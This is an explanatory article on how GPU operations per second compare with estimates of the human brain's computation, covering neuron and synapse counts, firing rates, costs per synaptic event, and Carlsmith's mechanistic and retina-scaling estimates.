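# How many neurons' worth of computation does a GPU perform? Comparing AI chips with the human brain

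## What is a neuron's work, and what is a GPU's?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a computer chip that carries out many simple calculations at once, and GPUs do most of the arithmetic behind current artificial intelligence. Comparisons between computers and the human brain date from the early years of computing. In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), the Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo traces them to a short book by John von Neumann, who pioneered the design that most computers still follow. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil later based forecasts of AI on when available hardware would match the brain. Carlsmith (2020) reviewed this line of argument for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

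The usual method is to divide a chip's operations per second by an estimate for the brain and interpret the result as a number of neurons or whole brains. Estimates for the brain vary so widely that the same chip can equal a thousandth of a brain or a hundred brains, partly because chips and brains have no natural unit of computation in common.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons. A long fibre, the axon, carries the cell's signal to contact points called synapses, where a thin gap separates the axon from the next neuron. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain different concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions inside and outside the cell, which creates a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals push that voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels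 in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, runs down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross the gap, open channels in the receiving neuron and shift its voltage slightly.

Some synapses raise the receiving cell's voltage and others lower it, by different amounts. Neuroscientists often summarize the expected effect of one spike at one synapse as a single number, the synaptic weight. In the simplest description, a neuron keeps a running total, to which each arriving spike adds the positive or negative weight of its synapse. When the total reaches the threshold, the neuron fires a spike of its own. All its spikes have roughly the same size and shape, so it transmits information through how often and when it fires.

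A synaptic event is one spike arriving at one synapse, and it is the usual unit for counting the brain's operations. According to Luo, a mammalian neuron sends its output to about a thousand others, so one spike causes about a thousand synaptic events.

### How many there are

Herculano-Houzel (2009) reports in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that the human brain has 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with only a tenth of its mass. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer part, has 82% of the mass but 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the total. People still cite the older figure of 100 billion, but the senior neuroscientists Herculano-Houzel asked could not name a source for it.

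The newer figure is also based on little data, from only four brains, all male. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) calculated that a sample this small can only place the average between about 73 and 99 billion. He also found a second study using the same method, in which the brains of five elderly women averaged 67 billion, and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference. Counts for the cortex alone vary as well. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages from about 10 to 21 billion. These differences matter little for comparisons with chips, because an error of a factor of two is small next to the other uncertainties, several of which are factors of ten or more.

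Synapses are harder to count, because only an electron microscope shows them and they start to decay soon after death. Most estimates Carlsmith saw give the average neuron 1,000 to 10,000 synapses and the whole brain 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). Direct measurements exist for the neocortex, which forms most of the human cortex. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* reports an average of 164 trillion synapses in five young men, calculated by multiplying the density of synapses seen under the microscope by the volume of tissue. *Aging and the human neocortex* gives a figure of about 150 trillion.

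The often-quoted figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron applies to the neocortex. BioNumbers' database entry *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* gives it for some 20 billion neocortical neurons. Wikipedia applied it to the whole brain, a mistake that AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* points out. Multiplying 7,000 by the brain's 86 billion neurons would give 600 trillion synapses, but the AI Impacts estimate that Carlsmith cites is 180 to 320 trillion, an average of 2,000 to 3,700 per neuron. A neuron's worth of computation therefore depends on which neurons are counted. To interpret a claim that a chip equals so many million neurons, one needs to know whether the figure is based on cortical neurons or on an average across the whole brain, where most neurons are in the cerebellum.

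### How often neurons fire

A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second, and its average is usually far below its maximum. Luo puts the highest rate at about 1,000 spikes per second, but recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10. Even these may be too high, since electrodes tend to detect the more active cells and miss the many that hardly ever fire.

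Energy also limits how often neurons fire. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He therefore assumes an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, a thousandth of the maximum or less. The average rate determines how many synaptic events occur in the brain each second, so an estimate of total computation that assumes every neuron fires at its maximum rate will be far too high. The maximum rate is relevant to how quickly one neuron can respond to another.

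### What a GPU does

A GPU does arithmetic on stored numbers. This work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in a format like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The most common operation in a neural network is to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum, which engineers call a multiply-add and count as two FLOP. Chips built for this work are called accelerators, and GPUs are the most common kind.

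NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* shows where a large FLOP/s figure comes from. Its example, the A100, has 108 processing units and a clock that ticks 1.41 billion times a second. The guide's peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers implies that each unit completes about a thousand multiply-adds per tick:

108 units × 1,024 multiply-adds × 2 FLOP × 1.41 billion ticks ≈ 312 trillion FLOP/s

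The clock is no faster than that of an ordinary computer. The total is large because some 110,000 multiply-adds happen on every tick.

A GPU keeps most of the numbers it works on in memory separate from its processing units. In the H200, a later chip, 132 processing units share 141 gigabytes of this memory and can read 4.8 terabytes a second from it, according to Elafrou and Collignon (2024) in *Introduction to CUDA Performance Optimization*. At that rate, called the memory bandwidth, reading the whole memory once takes about 29 milliseconds, or tens of millions of clock ticks. A smaller store on the chip itself is quicker to reach but holds only 50 megabytes. The brain has no such division, because a synapse both stores a weight and applies it.

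A GPU can therefore sit idle while it waits for data. How often this happens depends on how many operations the program performs on each byte it fetches. NVIDIA's guide compares two runs of the same network layer on an older chip, the V100, which needs up to 139 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. When the layer processes 512 inputs together, it performs 315 operations per byte, so arithmetic limits its speed. With a single input, it performs only one operation per byte, and the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory.

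### How a language model uses the chip

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Training sets its parameters, often billions of numbers, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To produce a token, the chip represents the text so far as lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the lists by tables of parameters. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a score for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text, and begins the next pass.

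A layer that turns a list of D numbers into a list of F numbers has D × F parameters. Each of the F results is a weighted sum of the D inputs, which takes D multiplications and almost as many additions. Processing B tokens therefore takes about 2 × B × D × F FLOP, or two FLOP per parameter per token. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the same formula. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count toward the total. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token. This estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

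### A synapse as a stored weight

Conversions of neurons into FLOP/s mostly rely on a resemblance between neurons and the units of an artificial network. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter and adds up the products. In one common design, it outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron adds up the weights of the synapses at which spikes arrive, and fires if the total is high enough. On this view, a synapse is a stored parameter and a synaptic event is a multiply-add.

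Even if one accepts the analogy, the FLOP count is uncertain by a factor of two. Carlsmith counts one FLOP per spike, for adding the weight to the running total, because a spike either arrives or does not and so requires no multiplication. If an artificial unit's input instead corresponds to a neuron's firing rate, each input requires a multiplication and an addition, or two FLOP. But a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so this would be fewer than two FLOP per spike.

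More seriously, the analogy is an assumption, and real neurons depart from it in several ways. The probability that a spike releases neurotransmitter is below 10% at some synapses and above 90% at others. A spike's effect rises and fades over time, so it can matter whether two spikes arrive together. Luo describes dendrites that amplify their inputs beyond simple addition. Neurons also influence each other through direct electrical contacts and chemicals that diffuse across groups of cells, and the weights change with use.

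Carlsmith suspects that much of this takes little computation to imitate or is safe to leave out. Adding randomness to a program is easy, for instance, and most models of neural networks leave out the random release. The experts he consulted disagreed, partly about where the burden of proof lies. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. Recording from all the synapses of a single neuron at once might settle the question, but nobody could do that when he wrote.

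A GPU can also use each of its weights far more often than the brain uses each synapse. A synapse that receives one spike a second does one operation a second. An A100 at its peak rate could use every 16-bit number in its 80 gigabytes of memory almost 4,000 times a second. A chip can therefore do as many operations per second as a large number of synapses while storing far fewer weights.

For these reasons, Carlsmith avoids the phrase "FLOP/s equivalent to the brain". He compares it to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can build a bridge from bricks, but the question has no answer until one says what the bricks must achieve. He instead asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the tasks a brain performs, given the right software. "Brain-equivalent" can still serve as a unit for the amount of hardware whose FLOP/s equal a stated estimate for one human brain.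 Like horsepower, it measures the rate of work but not what the work achieves.

### What "how many brains?" can mean

The question "how many brains is a GPU?" can be about throughput, serial speed or the number of copies. Throughput is the total work done per second, however many tasks it is spread over. FLOP/s measure it on a chip, and synaptic events per second measure it in a brain. The usual estimate divides one by the other, so it compares only throughput. Serial speed is the number of steps completed per second when each step needs the result of the one before. For example, a language model must finish one token before it can start the next, and a neuron must receive a signal before it can respond to it. A copy is one running instance of a trained model, working on its own task.

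An H100, another of NVIDIA's accelerators, shows how these come apart. To write one token of one text, it has to fetch every active parameter from memory, and its arithmetic units spend most of that time waiting. The same fetch can serve other texts as well. By the calculation in How To Scale Your Model, the chip can advance about 300 texts by one token each before arithmetic, rather than memory, becomes the bottleneck. Going from one text to 300 therefore multiplies both the throughput and the number of copies by up to 300, and no single text gets written any faster. (The sum ignores the memory that each text needs for itself, which lowers the gain.)

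A high peak rate does little for a task that is one long chain of steps. NVIDIA gives the example of a program with a single thread, or sequence of instructions, that performs 16,000 operations on 16 bytes of data. Memory doesn't limit this program, but almost the entire chip is idle while it runs.

Brains combine high throughput with slow steps. Luo gives the example of a professional tennis player, who sees a serve, moves into position and returns the ball within a few hundred milliseconds. The fastest transmission across a chemical synapse takes about one millisecond, so at most a few hundred such steps can happen in a row. Most of the work therefore has to happen in many neurons at once. A data centre operator can divide the throughput of its chips among more or fewer copies of an AI model, within the limits of the chips' memory, but all of a brain's throughput belongs to one person.

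## How many operations per second does counting synapses and spikes give?

The most common estimate of the brain's throughput counts synaptic events and gives each one a cost in FLOP:

synapses × mean firing rate × FLOP per synaptic event = FLOP/s

Carlsmith assumes 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which multiply to 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synaptic events per second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each event and arrives at 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

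Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method because it estimates how much arithmetic a program would need to imitate the brain's mechanisms. The program only has to reproduce the signals each neuron sends in response to its inputs, since what happens inside a neuron can affect the rest of the brain only through those signals. Besides handling synaptic events, the program must compute when each neuron fires and change the weights as the brain learns. Carlsmith budgets for these two tasks separately.

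The top of the range is ten thousand times the bottom. The synapse count and the firing rate each contribute a factor of ten, and the number of operations per event contributes a factor of a hundred. The estimate is near either end of the range only if all three quantities are high or all three are low. The middle of the range, counted in powers of ten, is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

### How often the average neuron fires

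The best evidence for a low firing rate is Lennie's calculation from the brain's energy supply. After each spike, pumps use energy to move ions back across the cell's membrane. From the energy used per spike and the energy available, Lennie calculated that cortical neurons can sustain an average of only 0.16 spikes per second, as Carlsmith reports. Even with values that all tend to underestimate the energy per spike, he got only 0.94 spikes per second. At 13 spikes per second, the brain would need more energy than the whole body uses.

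Recordings give somewhat higher firing rates. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts typical resting rates in the human cortex and hippocampus at 0.5 to 4 spikes per second, based largely on recordings from patients. During tasks, some cortical neurons may average 10 to 20 or more.

The quiet neurons that electrodes miss may explain much of the gap between these figures and Lennie's. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. If a tenth of neurons fired four times a second and the rest hardly ever fired, the average would be 0.4 spikes per second. Carlsmith still considers an average of 10 possible, though it would mean that Lennie was wrong by a factor of 10 to 100. That rate would raise the top of Carlsmith's range to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

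Multiplying the averages also hides some uncertainty. If neurons with many synapses fire more often than others, the brain has more synaptic events than the product suggests. But a spike that reaches more synapses also uses more energy. A brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron may not have enough energy for its neurons to average one spike per second, so the highest synapse count and the highest firing rate might not be possible together.

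### What happens when the rate is too high

Many published estimates assume far more activity than this. Carlsmith lists several, including those by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), Kurzweil (1999) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). Only Tegmark's uses a rate as low as one spike per second, while Kurzweil's uses 200.

A more recent estimate, in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025), uses the maximum firing rate. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second and by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per spike, which gives 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 1.72 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

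After a spike, a neuron cannot fire again for a short time, which Ma and Guo put at 0.5 to 1 millisecond. Their rate of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second would therefore require every neuron to fire again as soon as it could. In their own simulations, each neuron in a fully connected group of ten fired about 340 times a second. With only a fifth of the connections, the neurons fired a few times and then stopped. Ma and Guo also cite Lennie's study for the brain's energy use, but the average firing rate it allows is about a thousandth of theirs or less.

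Their cost per spike is much less unusual. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, it comes to about one FLOP per synaptic event, the same as Carlsmith's lowest cost. With 0.1 to 1 spike per second, their formula would give about 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. The firing rate accounts for nearly all of the difference. (Their abstract gives a higher figure still, 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. That one comes from a separate calculation of how much stored information the brain could work through per second, and depends on their own theory of how groups of neurons store it.)

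A wrong firing rate can also go unnoticed if another error offsets it. In *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?*, a post on a Princeton research group's website, Adams (2013) assumes a billion neurons with a thousand incoming connections each, 100 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike received. The product is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, exactly the middle of Carlsmith's range. But the brain has 86 times as many neurons, and they fire at most about a hundredth as often. The two errors almost cancel, because 86 billion neurons at one spike per second would give 8.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. Adams warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

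The table recalculates each estimate with one spike per second and leaves the other inputs alone.

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per event | Operations per second | The same at 1 spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10 | 1 | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
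| Kurzweil | 10<sup>14</sup> | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Tegmark | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1 | 1 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Adams | 10<sup>12</sup> | 100 | 10 | 10<sup>15</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Ma and Guo | 8.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 8.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1,000 to 2,000 | 1 | 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 8.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 8.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

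An operation means something slightly different in each row. Bostrom, for example, counts five bits per signal and rounds his total to 10<sup>17</sup>. With the lower rate, Adams's estimate falls well below the others, because a higher rate no longer makes up for the missing neurons. The rest lie within a factor of about 30 of one another. As Carlsmith points out, this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of these estimates count synaptic events and would all be wrong if that is the wrong thing to count.

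### What one spike costs at a synapse

The lowest figure, one FLOP, covers a single addition. The numbers involved don't have to be very precise. Carlsmith cites an estimate that noise limits a neuron's voltage to about a hundred distinguishable levels. Estimates from other studies for the strength of a synapse range from two levels to at least 26. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers, which have 256 possible values, would be enough, whereas ordinary FLOPs use 16 or 32 bits.

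The highest figure, 100 FLOP, relies heavily on one researcher's estimate. The effect of a spike rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds, and in 2010 the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that calculating this curve takes 40 FLOP. Carlsmith raised the figure to 100 in case he had missed anything. Two of the experts he consulted thought that a program could summarise the curve fairly easily or leave it out.

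Sarpeshkar's own total for the brain was at least 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. He used 240 trillion synapses, 5 spikes per second and about 50 FLOP per synaptic event, including 10 for learning. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second, his other figures would give about 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s.

Both ends of Carlsmith's range also assume that a program does no work at a synapse until a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. With an update every millisecond, 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses need 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> updates per second, most of them at synapses where nothing has happened. Artificial networks waste work in a similar way when they multiply by zero. Carlsmith sees this waste as an engineering problem, because a better program or chip could skip the idle synapses. If they can't be skipped, the total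 rises by a few orders of magnitude.

### Working out when a neuron fires

Determining whether neurons fire can add substantially to the operation count, even though each neuron has thousands of synapses. A program may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second to see whether it has reached its threshold, while the average synapse receives at most about one spike a second.

The cost of each check depends on how much detail the program includes. Carlsmith compares several models, each applied to 10<sup>11</sup> neurons:

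- A unit like those in artificial networks takes about one FLOP. Updating it every 10 milliseconds costs 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s.
- A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons, such as a burst of fast firing that then slows down. It takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in total.
- The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, follows the flow of different ions through the membrane. It takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

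Carlsmith uses 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> as his range here too, and suspects that the Hodgkin-Huxley model includes more than a program would need. The checks might also take less computation than this. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculate all at once when it would have fired.

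Experiments provide some support for simple models. In a 2005 test, a simple model predicted the timing of 96% of a more detailed model's spikes to within two milliseconds. A review found that simple models did less well on real neurons, predicting 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, a common type of neuron in the cortex. But in those experiments, researchers kept the neurons in a dish and fed a current directly into the cell body, whereas in a living brain the signals first have to pass through the dendrites.

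### Do dendrites add much?

In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues tested how far dendrites depart from simple addition by using two small networks to predict the behaviour of a detailed model of a pyramidal cell. One network added all the inputs at once and explained 82% of the variation in the model's behaviour. The other first combined the inputs in separate groups, roughly as branches of a dendrite might, and explained 94%. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded from dendrites in living animals and found that they produced their own spikes five to ten times as often as the cell bodies did. The brain has little energy to spare, so if dendritic spikes use as much energy as Moore and colleagues suspect, the spikes probably do something useful.

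Dario Amodei, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, gave Carlsmith an argument for why the extra computation should nevertheless be small. A dendrite is a branching tree, so it cannot have more places where signals combine than it has inputs. In a simple model, a neuron with 1,000 inputs uses 1,000 FLOP to add them up and 10 FLOP to compute its output. If the neuron instead has ten branches with 100 inputs each, and each branch also uses 10 FLOP to compute its own output, the total rises from 1,010 to 1,120 FLOP. Even with a separate branch for every input, the total would grow only about elevenfold.

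This argument works only if the program goes through all 1,000 inputs at every step, but Carlsmith's main estimate counts only the spikes that arrive. At one spike per second per synapse, a neuron with 1,000 inputs receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes one FLOP to process. If the program also had to recalculate 100 branches every millisecond at 10 FLOP each, the dendrites would need a thousand times as many FLOP as the synaptic events. The program might avoid this by recalculating a branch only when a spike arrives there. Under Carlsmith's count, the argument therefore limits the FLOP needed for dendrites only if a program can skip idle branches as well as idle synapses.

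Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected that a few extra units per neuron would be enough to represent the dendrites. He warns, however, that the way he found experts probably favoured people who believe the brain's work takes relatively little computation.

### A deep network for one neuron

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found evidence for a much higher number of operations per second. In a 2020 preprint that Carlsmith discusses, they trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one pyramidal cell. They sent random spikes to the simulated cell's synapses, and the network had to predict the cell's voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond.

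They needed a network with seven layers and 128 channels (parallel sets of units) per layer, though the version they published in 2021 gives five to eight layers. The network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Given a millisecond with a spike and one without, it rated the first as more likely to contain a spike 99% of the time. Since most milliseconds contain no spike, a network with that score could still raise quite a few false alarms.

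Most of the difficulty came from one type of channel, the NMDA receptor, whose slow action complicates how a neuron combines its inputs. When the researchers removed its effect from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

Carlsmith calculated what the seven-layer network costs to run. Each millisecond, the first layer processes 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps in 128 channels:

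1,278 × 35 × 128 ≈ 5.7 million multiply-adds

The other six layers take another 3.4 million. The total, rounded up to 10 million multiply-adds per millisecond, is 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s for one neuron, or 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. That is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Some of these operations process inputs that received no spike, but skipping them would save at most the first layer's share and leave the total far above his range.

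The experiment shows that the simulated cell is hard to imitate with a standard artificial network, but not that a neuron does 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s of useful work. Predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, as Carlsmith notes, but that doesn't mean the hurricane could do the supercomputer's work. The network also had to match the exact voltage and the timing of each spike, and the brain may not depend on either so precisely. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the timing of individual spikes matters or only how many a neuron fires over some period.

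The number of operations also depends on how one imitates the neuron. The network ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation it copied. Its designers thought a smaller network could probably do the same job, and they regarded the network's size as an upper limit on the complexity of the neuron they modelled. But the simulation may leave out things that matter in a living cell, and the network doesn't learn as a neuron does.

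Beniaguev and his colleagues suggested a direct test in which researchers would try to teach a living neuron a task that a network of this size can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron succeeded, that would be strong evidence that neurons make use of their complexity. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

### An estimate of 10<sup>21</sup> from 2015

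The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers had already proposed a similar total, 1.075 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, in 2015, and Carlsmith includes it in his review. Dettmers compared a neuron to an entire convolutional network, a type of artificial network often used to recognise images. In his model, the branches of a dendrite act as filters that combine signals from different places and moments. Almost all of his total comes from the cerebellum, where large neurons called Purkinje cells can each have about 100,000 synapses. He considered the figure a lower limit because it leaves out the work of proteins and genes inside the cell, among other things.

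Even if the brain has 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s works out to a million FLOP per synaptic event at an average of one spike per second. Kurzweil's upper estimate in 2005, meant to cover complex interactions in the dendrites, was a thousand. Dettmers also put the firing rate of most neurons at 50 to 1,000 spikes per second, far more than the brain's energy supply can support on average.

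The model leaves out proteins and genes, but it could still overestimate the arithmetic needed to do what the brain does. Its operation count would be a lower limit only if every operation in the model were necessary, and nobody has shown this. A convolutional network may describe how a dendrite combines signals and still do far more arithmetic than the task requires. If Amodei's argument about branching trees is right, a program could do the same work with much less arithmetic.

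### Learning and slower signals

A brain changes the strengths of its synapses as it works, and Carlsmith allows another 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event for this. Nobody knows how the brain learns, so he looks at how much computation known learning methods need. Hebbian rules, which change a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The standard way to train artificial networks sends information about errors backwards through the layers, which takes about as much computation as running the network forwards. A more elaborate model by Benna and Fusi (2016) gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't overwrite old ones too easily. Carlsmith very roughly estimates that this multiplies the computation by 2 to 30.

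Energy use suggests that learning accounts for a modest share of the brain's computation. Lennie attributed more than half of the neocortex's energy use to spikes and to keeping neurons ready to fire, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. If the number of operations is proportional to energy, including learning would at most double the total, though Carlsmith admits that it may not be proportional.

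Many of the changes involved in learning are also rare. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit, disappeared and formed over two weeks. Even if imitating each such change took many operations, it would add little to the number of operations per second. But other changes take only milliseconds, and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording argued that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which far outnumber its synapses. If so, an estimate based on synapses could be much too low.

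The brain also uses slower signals. Some are chemicals that spread across groups of cells, including small proteins called neuropeptides. Releasing one packet of neuropeptides can take several hundred spikes. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons. Some respond to nearby neurons within hundreds of milliseconds, but many of their signals take seconds. Carlsmith expects these slower signals to add little to the operation count, because they can take little arithmetic to imitate even if they matter a great deal to behaviour.

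Adding the high-end estimates for synaptic events, firing and learning gives about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds to powers of ten, so he reports this as 10<sup>17</sup>.

Recent papers use different values from this range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Carlsmith's preferred figure. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> and uses 10<sup>16</sup>. It also says that including dendrites, glia and slower chemical signals would raise the estimate by orders of magnitude, whereas Carlsmith expects glia and slower chemical signals to make little difference. Using 10<sup>16</sup> instead of 10<sup>15</sup> divides the number of brain-equivalents in any chip or data centre by ten.

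## Do other ways of estimating the brain's computation agree?

Estimates based on synaptic events assume that these events are the right thing to count. The functional method, as Carlsmith calls it, avoids that assumption. It takes the computation a program needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Another method uses the brain's energy supply to estimate an upper limit on its computation.

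### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec applied the functional method to the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood it better than most of the brain, and robot vision programs already did some of the same work. The retina sends its output through the optic nerve, a bundle of about a million fibres. Each fibre comes from one ganglion cell and carries signals about one patch of the image, such as an edge or a movement. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, assumed that the retina processes ten images per second and that a program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement:

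1 million patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second

By his reckoning, the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the whole brain would need 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second. (An instruction is not exactly a FLOP, but the difference is small next to the other uncertainties.)

With 100 billion neurons, this comes to 1,000 instructions per second per neuron. Moravec thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed spikes per second. His estimate was for efficient programs that do the combined job of about a thousand neurons without simulating each one. Some evidence suggests this is possible. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study by Wärnberg and Kumar reporting that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons.

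The factor of 100,000 is harder to defend. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10<sup>13</sup>. He switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons, objecting that the two tissues differ too much in structure to compare by volume. Estimates of the retina's weight also differ. Moravec used 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times as heavy, while Sarpeshkar's 0.4 grams makes it about 4,000 times as heavy.

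Carlsmith considers scaling up from the retina to the whole brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and gets factors between a thousand and a million. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by these factors gives 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> instructions per second for the brain.

Moravec's figure also covers only part of what the retina does. The retina adapts to different levels of light, anticipates the path of moving objects, signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear, and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements.

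More recent models of the retina use far more arithmetic. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained an artificial network to predict when a salamander's ganglion cells would fire in response to natural images. Running it takes about 20 billion FLOP/s, but most of that work is in the early layers, which many cells can share. If the network made predictions for 2,500 cells at once, it would use about 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP/s per cell. For the 5 to 15 cells in a typical experiment, it uses closer to 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> per cell. Batty and colleagues (2017) modeled primate cells with another kind of network. Carlsmith estimates that it uses 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s per cell, assuming each cell needs its own network.

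At 10<sup>7</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s per cell, the retina's million ganglion cells come to 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up to the brain gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. The estimates probably differ partly because these networks have to predict the cells' spikes, whereas Moravec's programs only had to find edges and movement.

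The networks may also be larger than necessary. The salamander network processes black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels. Networks that recognise objects can process ten colour images of 224 by 224 pixels a second with about half as many FLOP/s, and they probably perform some of the same processing as the retina. Carlsmith therefore treats the higher figures as only weak evidence that his range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> is too low.

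### Can the retina stand for the whole brain?

The retina has to fit inside the eye and let light through, and it probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain. Signals pass through it mostly in one direction, while the cortex has more connections and more feedback loops. If learning and feedback take a lot of computation, scaling up from the retina underestimates the brain's computation.

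Moravec argued that scaling up from the retina could instead overestimate the brain's computation, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several retina researchers whom Carlsmith consulted were fairly sympathetic to scaling up. But none of this evidence measures how much computation a piece of cortex does compared with a piece of retina, and the method depends on that ratio.

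### Scaling up from image recognition

Carlsmith also applies the method to the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. In a shorter account of his findings, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he starts from EfficientNet-B2, an artificial network that sorts images into categories using about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, and at that speed the network would use about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s.

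To estimate the whole brain's computation from the network's, Carlsmith has to guess two numbers. The first is how much more computation the network would need to recognise images as well as a person. Such networks sort images into a thousand categories with roughly human accuracy, but people recognise many more categories and cope better with unfamiliar images. The second is the share of the brain's capacity used to recognise images. The visual cortex has about 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, but it also contributes to movement, prediction and learning.

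For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that matching a person would take 100 times as much computation, and that recognising images takes up 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain:

10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.01% to 0.1%) = 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s

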